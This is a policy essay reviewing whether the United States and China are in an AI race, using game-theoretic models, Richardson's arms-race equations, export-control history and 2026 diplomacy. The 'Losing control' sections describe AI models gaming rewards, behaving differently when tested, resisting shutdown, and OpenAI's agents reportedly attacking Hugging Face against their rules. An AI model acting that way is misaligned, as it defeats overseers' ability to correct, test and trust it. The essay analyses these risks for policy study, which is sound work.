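They write that attacking a peaceful competitor in this way would be monstrous, but their main point is that people don't ordinarily mean such an attack when they talk about winning a race. Officials who do mean it should say so publicly.

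Arbel and Tokson recognise that recursive self-improvement could make a lead last, but argue that this would require exponential growth, whereas technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. They conclude that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves. Their argument does not fully support this conclusion, because a follower whose systems have begun improving themselves gains ground only as research slows down, as in the earlier table of research speeds, or by copying the leader's work. They also cite scaling laws, but these do not show how much a better model speeds up research.

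Arbel and Tokson's case depends mainly on how easily AI can be copied. They accept that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. They argue that those leads rest on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI spreads through published papers, hired researchers and access to the models. But frontier AI runs on chips made by extreme ultraviolet lithography, so a country that controlled the machines might slow a rival that knew every algorithm. They partly accept this, saying that a sustainable lead may depend on chips, data centres and power.

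An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage. It adds that the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. A laboratory lead of a few months might therefore disappear before the military could use it.

Späth (2026) disagrees in *The Great AI Game*, arguing that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, while other countries can get what they need without building frontier models. He cites a test in which 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven targeting system matched a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven also helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. These examples are good evidence that AI can give a country a large advantage in a war against a weaker state, but they do not show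 that the first of two great powers to field such a system will dominate the other. Späth himself describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which openly available models catch up with the frontier within months.

Arbel and Tokson concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", and they oppose racing for it mainly because nobody knows how to control it. Their argument that leads are small and temporary is therefore most convincing for AI that falls short of superintelligence.

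### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) tries to make such assumptions explicit. Jake Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some things and poor at others. They also ask whether catching up is easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds.

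| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to catch up | 1. A struggle to reach and secure the frontier first | 2. The United States leads alone and must decide how to use its power |
| Superintelligence, easy to catch up | 3. Rapid spread, so defence matters more than containment | 4. A brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to catch up | 5. A long contest in innovation | 6. A comfortable American lead |
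| Limited AI, easy to catch up | 7. A contest to spread AI systems abroad | 8. A commercial contest like the one over 5G |

A policy that suits one world can be wasteful or harmful in another. A new Manhattan Project might make sense in world 1, but in world 3 a single national champion would add little security, because rivals would quickly copy whatever it built. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely while guarding against the worst ones.

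A lasting lead is most plausible in worlds 1 and 2, where superintelligence arrives and catching up is hard. The essay gives no probabilities, but suppose each condition has a 50 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25 percent. If self-improvement makes catching up harder, so that the chance that it is hard rises to 80 percent once superintelligence arrives, the chance of both is 40 percent. If superintelligence instead makes catching up easier, because secrets become easier to steal, the chance of both falls below 25 percent.

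Even world 2 might not last. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" once the United States had superintelligence. None of their three questions covers nuclear deterrence, either. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a country with a decisive advantage must be able to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which depends on several demanding technical conditions. In some versions of worlds 1 and 2, the United States would therefore have only a partial advantage.

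### Locking in a temporary lead

Advocates of racing can reply that a leader can keep its lead by using it well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their view that, beyond a certain point, the advantage could last indefinitely or even grow. It also quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. There was little sign of such a lead in May 2026, when Arbel and Tokson observed that the leading labs were changing places on the leaderboards every month.

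*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives a stronger version, in which AI automates most of the research and the best AI makes the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow from then on. This leaves out the possibility that the follower copies the leader's work.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, models how gaps between two economies in AI quality, use and hardware change over time. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Copying and delays in investment work against this cycle. In simulations covering a wide range of assumptions, the early lead either fades or compounds until one economy dominates.

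A simple calculation with invented figures shows how two similar contests could end differently. Suppose reinvestment adds 30 percent to a gap each year. A gap of 10 points grows to 26 after ten years if copying removes 20 percent a year, but shrinks to 3.5 if copying removes 40 percent.

Sytsma finds that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion, so critics cannot show that any lead will be partial and short-lived just by ruling out runaway self-improvement. But his result depends on the assumption that AGI can fully replace human labour, and he leaves out misuse and loss of control. The advantage in his model is also economic, and a much poorer country could still have nuclear weapons.

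Compounding alone would not make a leader's advantage permanent. A leader that used force or threats would need to find and disable its rivals' important data centres and chip factories, and keep watching for new ones, without suffering unacceptable retaliation. A leader that tried to outgrow its rivals would need the bloc described earlier, with more than half of world output, and would have to keep its technology from spreading.

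Forethought points out that such a bloc might have trouble holding together. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the world economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could keep a bloc of democracies together, and a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

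Shutting out other democracies would be unpopular in the United States because it would conflict with American values and make Americans poorer for a time. Forethought suggests that a small group that had seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government and the economy could enforce the policy more easily. A lead secured this way would undermine the claim that American dominance would be good for the world.

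The leader would also have to act quickly, and so would anyone trying to stop it. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by intervening while the gap is small than after it widens. A rival that expected the United States to lock in its lead would therefore have reason to act before the lead looked decisive.

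## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some opponents of racing accept much of what Aschenbrenner claims about superintelligence and argue that those claims make racing a terrible idea. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin with two assumptions that they think the argument for a race needs: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If the advantage were not decisive, a country could safely come second, and if rival governments did not understand superintelligence's importance, they would have no motive to race.

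Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race greatly raises the risk of a war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of giving whoever controls it enough power to end democracy at home. They do not try to show that either assumption is true.

### Why a rival might not wait

A government that expected a rival's AI project to cancel out its own nuclear deterrent might attack the project while it still could. Katzke and Futerman think the government might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

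They see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. First, China might be unaware of what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the main reason for an American race would disappear. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but data centres, power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Third, China might think its chances of winning were good enough to leave American data centres alone, but then the race would have to be very close, and neither side could spare time for safety.

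Spying creates a further dilemma. If China can steal the research, it can keep up, and the United States gets no decisive advantage. If tight security prevents the theft, China loses its main alternative to force. That security would also concentrate the work at a few sites, which are easier to destroy.

This reasoning works best if governments are certain of both assumptions, but they may not be. An American official might think there is a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would be decisive and consider that enough to justify racing. Chinese officials who put the chance at 5 percent would have little reason to risk a nuclear war over it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely, but they think a government would be much more willing to risk one if a rival's AI were visibly improving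 itself.

Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, and they add the danger of being overtaken, since a country that starts a race can lose it. Katzke and Futerman describe the three dangers they identify as successive barriers a state would have to overcome to win. If a country had an 80 percent chance of getting past each barrier, a figure invented for illustration, and the chances were independent, it would have a 51 percent chance of getting past all three. If it also had only an 80 percent chance of finishing first, its chance of a good outcome would fall to 41 percent.

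### Losing control of the AI

An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would probably have to act on its own, unlike a nuclear weapon, which needs people to launch it. Katzke and Futerman define loss of control as losing the ability to meaningfully constrain such a system, even if it began to act in ways nobody intended.

This could happen because developers train AI by rewarding results that stand in for what they really want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a system does much more easily than why it does it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Tests can fail to reveal which goal a system has, because frontier models can frequently detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent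 its shutdown, since being shut down would keep it from achieving almost any goal it had.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and thought it was hard to be extremely confident either that the danger to humanity's survival was large or that there was none.

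Katzke and Futerman give no estimate, but they argue that the danger of losing control of AI is greater if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. Methods that control one generation of AI might then fail on a much stronger one, and there would be little time to develop new methods. The harm would be greater too, because an AI that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower its owner's army. Advocates of racing therefore cannot easily assume that AI will improve extremely fast when they estimate the prize, but slowly and manageably when they estimate the danger.

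Some AI systems already pursue reward by knowingly breaking the rules meant to constrain them, according to Rendall and colleagues. They cite reports by OpenAI and the research organisation METR on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack suggests that developers cannot yet rely on their own agents to follow the rules. It cannot show whether anyone could control superintelligence, because that is still only a theoretical possibility.

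### Pressure to cut safety work

Rendall and colleagues think a race would leave less time, less money and fewer people for safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. With many projects under way, the least cautious one may determine what happens to everyone. A 2020 study they cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

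*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing to each other. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

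If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, also capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas when *μ* is 1.

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 50% | 0% |
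| Two teams, capabilities public | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 80% | 60% |
| Five teams, capabilities public | 83% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of *μ*, so they are not forecasts, but the comparisons between them are informative. Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these cases so does having fewer teams. More surprisingly, the race is safer when teams know less about one another, because two teams that know they are nearly level have a reason to skimp on safety.

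Real companies show some evidence of this pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) points to safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 and said that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Their complaint was about competition between firms, which would continue even if the United States and China stopped competing. A national race could still make the problem worse by weakening regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

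### When restraint is rational

People often assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, so countries will race even if racing is bad for all of them. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two countries get 60 each if both show restraint and 50 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice against a restrained rival (100 rather than 60) and against a racing one (50 rather than 0), so both race and get 50 each instead of 60.

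The example can also include a possible disaster that replaces both countries' payoffs with minus 200. Its probability is 20 percent if one country races and 30 percent if both do. A lone racer's average payoff then falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if no disaster | Chance of disaster | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 60 | 0% | 60 |
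| Race | Restraint | 100 | 20% | 40 |
| Restraint | Race | 0 | 20% | −40 |
| Race | Race | 50 | 30% | −25 |

Each country now does best to hold back if it expects the other to, but still does best to race if it expects the other to race. Both prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

In this example, a country should show restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 43 percent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their text only if the second number in each cell is the payoff for the country named at the left.) With those payoffs the threshold falls to 11 percent, and they conclude that a treaty could work even if inspectors were far from certain to catch cheating.

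They also think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors could check without learning many other military secrets. Inspectors would have to distinguish the project from ordinary commercial AI, which is already difficult because companies sell frontier models to the public and use the same models to develop their successors. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

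Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a general condition for stable restraint in a RAND report. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x* be the chance that a cautious country still wins against one that accelerates, and *c* the expected cost of the danger to each country. Mutual restraint is stable if

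(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, that gain is 16, so a danger with an expected loss above 16 is enough to support restraint. If coming second is worth nothing and a cautious country has only a 10 percent chance of winning, the gain rises to 40. Governments that believe the winner takes everything are therefore harder to restrain, and a believable promise to share the benefits would make restraint easier.

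Restraint also becomes harder as AGI approaches. In a many-round version of the game, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive by chance in any round. Suppose the gain from accelerating is 16 and *c* is 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as cautious development yields about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, cautious development has to yield 6 more.

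*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, models AI competition between the United States and China as a game. In the basic version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes their relationship less stable. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI. As in RAND's earlier game, restraint depends on governments fearing the technology as well as each other.

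### If the rival is already racing

Tan argues that even an enormous shared danger will not stop a race once it has begun. If a disaster would hurt both countries equally and waiting would not prevent it, each country faces the same harm whether or not it waits, so the harm gives it no reason to wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting conditions, in which countries deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off for it.

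Suppose that in the example above, the chance of disaster stays at 20 percent when a second country joins the race, rather than rising to 30 percent. The outcome for that country then averages 0 if it joins and minus 40 if it stays out. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the averages are minus 360 and minus 400, so joining is still better by 40.

Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption, so the danger cancels out in their game too once the rival accelerates. The main difference between the models is that Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries could avoid a race, while Tan assumes they are already in one.

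The danger cancels out only if a second racer doesn't add to it, and a second racer might well do so by forcing the leader to hurry. With the original figures, joining the race raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 30 percent, and a country does better to stay out, even when its rival races, if disaster has a value below minus 350. Tan's conclusion also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, the winner-takes-all claim that critics such as Arbel and Tokson reject.

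An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same idea to Washington and Beijing. No ordinary company would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but the essay argues that both governments would race knowing that AI was unsafe, because they fear defeat more. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

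Tan suggests sharing the winner's prize and making developers liable for the harm they risk. Liability could influence companies, but no court could easily impose it on the United States or China. Sharing the prize is more promising between states, although the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise once it had the advantage.

### If one government doubts the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way. If they do not, one sceptical government is enough to start the race. Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent if one country races and 7.5 percent if both do. By its own estimates, it gets 85 for racing alone and 60 for mutual restraint. If its rival races, it gets about 31 for racing and minus 10 for restraint. It will therefore race whatever its rival does. A more worried government that knows this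 will race too, because in the earlier table it gets minus 25 for joining the race and minus 40 for holding back.

Inspections would not solve this problem, because the sceptical government would race even if it knew that its rival was holding back. To stop racing, it would have to change its mind about the danger or about how much it would gain by winning. That government could be the United States. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

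They recommend that any country that finds ways to control advanced AI share them with its rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The rivals need not agree about the danger, because even a government that doubts it might adopt a safety method that was cheap and did not slow its research.

### Whether a leader could afford caution

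Aschenbrenner's main reply is that a country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader with a margin of 0.2 over the second team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a margin of 0.8, that chance falls to 20 percent.

But their model assigns the teams' capabilities by chance. It leaves out what a country might have to do to build such a margin, and it does not let the second team attack the leader or steal its work. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war suggests that a rival is more likely to hold back when it still thinks it can win. A margin wide enough to let the leader slow down might therefore also convince the rival that it had to act.

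Rendall and colleagues also question what Aschenbrenner expects to happen after the United States pulls ahead. He seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it at an acceptable cost. He also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead for safety. A president who thought the danger was exaggerated might use the extra time to get further ahead.

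In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps discusses how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Katzke and Futerman do not oppose all competition. They say the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without racing for superintelligence. China would be reassured by this distinction only if it could tell from outside which of the two the United States was doing.

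## Whether the United States and China are in an arms race

To tell whether two countries are in an arms race, one has to separate what each builds in response to the other from what it would build anyway. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who drove ambulances in the First World War, did this in the 1930s with a pair of equations:

change in *x* per year = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* per year = *lx* − *by* + *h*

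Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' armaments. The reaction coefficients, *k* and *l*, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients, *a* and *b*, measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each country back. The constants *g* and *h* represent reasons to build arms that don't depend on what the rival does. Richardson had grievances in mind, but for AI these reasons would also include profit.

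The build-up continues without limit if *kl* is greater than *ab*. Suppose both reaction coefficients are 0.3 and both restraint coefficients are 0.2. Then *kl* is 0.09 and *ab* is 0.04, so the build-up has no limit. If each country has 100 units of arms, and *g* and *h* are zero, the rival's arms add 30 units and the burden removes 20, so each country has 110 units a year later. The next year, each adds 11 more. With the coefficients swapped, both countries would cut their arms by 10 percent a year.

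One country's alarm is not enough to cause a runaway race, because the condition for one depends on the product of the two countries' reaction coefficients. The table sets *g* and *h* at 5 and shows where the build-ups end.

| American reaction | Chinese reaction | Restraint in each country | American and Chinese levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Both rise without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 250 and 150 |
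| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | About 63 and 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50 and 50 |

If China reacts only a third as strongly as the United States, the build-ups stop, but at a high level. If only the United States reacts, there is no arms race in the sense used here.

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. From 1909 to 1913, the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew by more each year, almost exactly as the model predicts for a runaway race. But he had only four yearly increases to work with, and later scholars had much less success applying the equations to other races. There is even less data on AI, so the equations are mainly useful for showing what to look for, which is whether either country would spend less if the other did.

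### What the two countries spend

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is a spending race. He noted in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. He instead sees an "adoption competition" over which country's organisations can put the technology to good use. He argues that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a tank or an aeroplane mattered more than having it first.

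Other figures also suggest that military spending on AI is small. The Pentagon's requests for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 figure is about 0.2 percent of that year's defence request, so Scharre's 1 percent must reflect later growth or a broader definition. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is rough because China does not publish such a figure, but it suggests that the two militaries were spending similar amounts.

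Countries can be in an arms race while spending only a small share of their budgets on it. The Manhattan Project took less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War, and it began as a reaction to a German bomb programme that turned out to have made little progress. The Pentagon's requests more than doubled in three years while officials cited China as a reason, and that growth is more informative than the size of the requests. Scharre himself worries about an arms race in speed, in which each military hands more decisions to machines because the other might, and this could happen without much more spending.

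Most of the money in AI is private. American companies attracted about 12 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, though the Chinese total leaves out much state support and so understates the national effort. Much of the American investment belongs in Richardson's *g*, the term in his model that does not depend on the rival's spending, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete mainly with one another for customers and would still do so if every Chinese laboratory closed.

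### What China's leaders want from AI

Since its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, China has put more emphasis on using the technology. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that Chinese AI should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. They target more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government could pursue these goals with models somewhat behind the best American ones.

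Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that such a race would presumably bring. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which a government would probably not allow if it thought those models were close to a decisive weapon.

Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the official documents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The government could turn these private projects into a national one if it changed its mind. It also wants military AI, whether or not it wants superintelligence. Segal describes a decade of "military-civil fusion", a policy that speeds the flow of technologies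 such as AI from civilian firms to the armed forces. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, says China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their adversaries, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Low Chinese spending on frontier models could also reflect a shortage of chips. A country that cannot buy enough chips for frontier models may talk about applications because they are what it can build with the chips it has. American export controls therefore make China's intentions harder to judge, since they reduce the spending that would reveal an ambition for superintelligence.

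### How each country responds to the other

The United States and China have reacted to each other most clearly over chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer reports that the policy came partly from a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The administration was therefore reacting partly to AGI that it feared China might build later.

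China responded by putting more money into making its own chips. The third phase of its state semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together. China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips since at least 2014, when the fund's first phase began, so the controls probably made an existing policy larger and more urgent.

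Each government has treated the same events as proof that it was right. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares reactions to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia H800s, chips whose performance Nvidia had reduced to comply with American export controls on China. A House committee took R1's success as a sign that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said R1 had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI. R1 also seemed to need much less compute than its American rivals, which might have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but American officials argued for building them faster.

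Export controls are hard to fit into Richardson's equations because they are meant to shrink the rival's build-up. They make each unit of AI more expensive for China, which raises its restraint coefficient, but they may also add to its grievances. Suppose both reaction coefficients are 0.1, both restraint coefficients are 0.2, and *g* and *h*, the American and Chinese independent reasons to build, are both 5. Each country then settles at a build-up of 50. If controls raise China's restraint coefficient to 0.3, China settles at 30 and the United States at 40. If they also double *h*, both countries return to 50.

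The controls seem to slow Chinese developers in the short run. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that cites Reuters, says the rule may delay Z.AI's next flagship model from late 2026 to early 2027 or beyond. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. These companies want to build larger models, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy because it wants to build its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

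The competition over chips looks most like an arms race, because each government's policy visibly responds to the other's. Military AI may be an arms race too, though the spending figures are too poor to show it. For superintelligence, there is strong evidence of American alarm and little evidence that China's leaders are reacting, so an American crash programme today would be closer to the third row of the table than to the first. But reaction coefficients can change. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" once the United States had superintelligence, which would mean a jump in China's coefficient.

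### How companies promoted the race

Talk of a race has been useful to the companies that would take part in it. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, describes how technology firms used the rivalry with China to influence American policy. A co-author summarises much of the study in the Transformer article.

Technology companies first used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones, though two years earlier he had traveled to Beijing to court the Chinese government. Military contractors used the same rivalry to argue for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His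 figure almost certainly left out private investment, in which the United States was far ahead. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". He later became Meta's chief AI officer. VOA reports that he published an essay in November 2026 saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

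Investors and foundations also played a part in this. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer, the fund manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, all of which would benefit from the build-out he recommends. Transformer also points to Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that funded research groups close to the Biden administration. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.

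A financial interest does not make a claim false, and the article accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger. The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia would earn more if it could sell to China. One administration cited the race to justify restricting exports, and the next cited it to justify removing restrictions on AI companies. Since people have used the idea of a race to support such different policies, its popularity in Washington is weak evidence of what China is doing. This history is a good reason to look for evidence that does not come from the companies.

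### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival's build-up before. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet Union flew the same few long-range bombers past Western observers more than once. American intelligence then predicted a fleet of several hundred, which the Soviet Union never built. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were also far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number seems to have been about four, and the United States already had more.

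Governments react to what they think a rival has. If a country adds 0.3 missiles a year for each one it thinks its rival has, it will add 60 a year when it believes the rival has 200, but only about one when it knows the rival has four. The mistaken belief in a missile gap helped produce an arms race in which the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1970.

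The comparison with AI is fair in some ways. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force. Similarly, companies that wanted contracts gave alarming accounts of Chinese AI. When DeepSeek released R1, Senator Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

But anyone can download and test a Chinese model, so its abilities are much harder to exaggerate than the number of missiles in a closed country. American leaders also usually say that their country is ahead. If there is a false gap today, it probably concerns what China intends to build, which satellites cannot observe.

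### Whether China wants restraint because it is behind

China often calls for international rules on AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai a year later. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Americans should not take these proposals at face value. It gives two reasons why China would want such rules. The first is that China would break them while American courts made American companies obey. The second is that China is behind in both models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

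Dodge and Hochberg also think that inspectors could not enforce limits, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as warnings. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny its adversaries chips, cloud computing, software and expertise. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote their paper's section on the current state of AI, so that section's facts need independent support.

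Dodge and Hochberg are right that China's calls for restraint are weak evidence of its intentions, because China would make them whether it feared AI or wanted time to catch up. But their second reason depends on the first. If both countries agreed to stop at their present level and kept their word, the United States would keep its lead. China would gain on the United States only if it cheated or if the rules slowed the United States more. The dispute is therefore mostly about verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could monitor the huge data centres of a superintelligence project, while Dodge and Hochberg are considering limits on AI in general, which would be much harder to check.

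China's lag also does not show that it is racing for superintelligence. It might want to catch up to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and it might dislike American dominance of the technology without expecting anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their talks on AI in Beijing in May led to no signed agreement, and American chips licensed for export were still not reaching China four months later, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). By late September officials from the two countries had held a first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

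At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to continue their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

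An incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents have broken into other systems, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche makes this point in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

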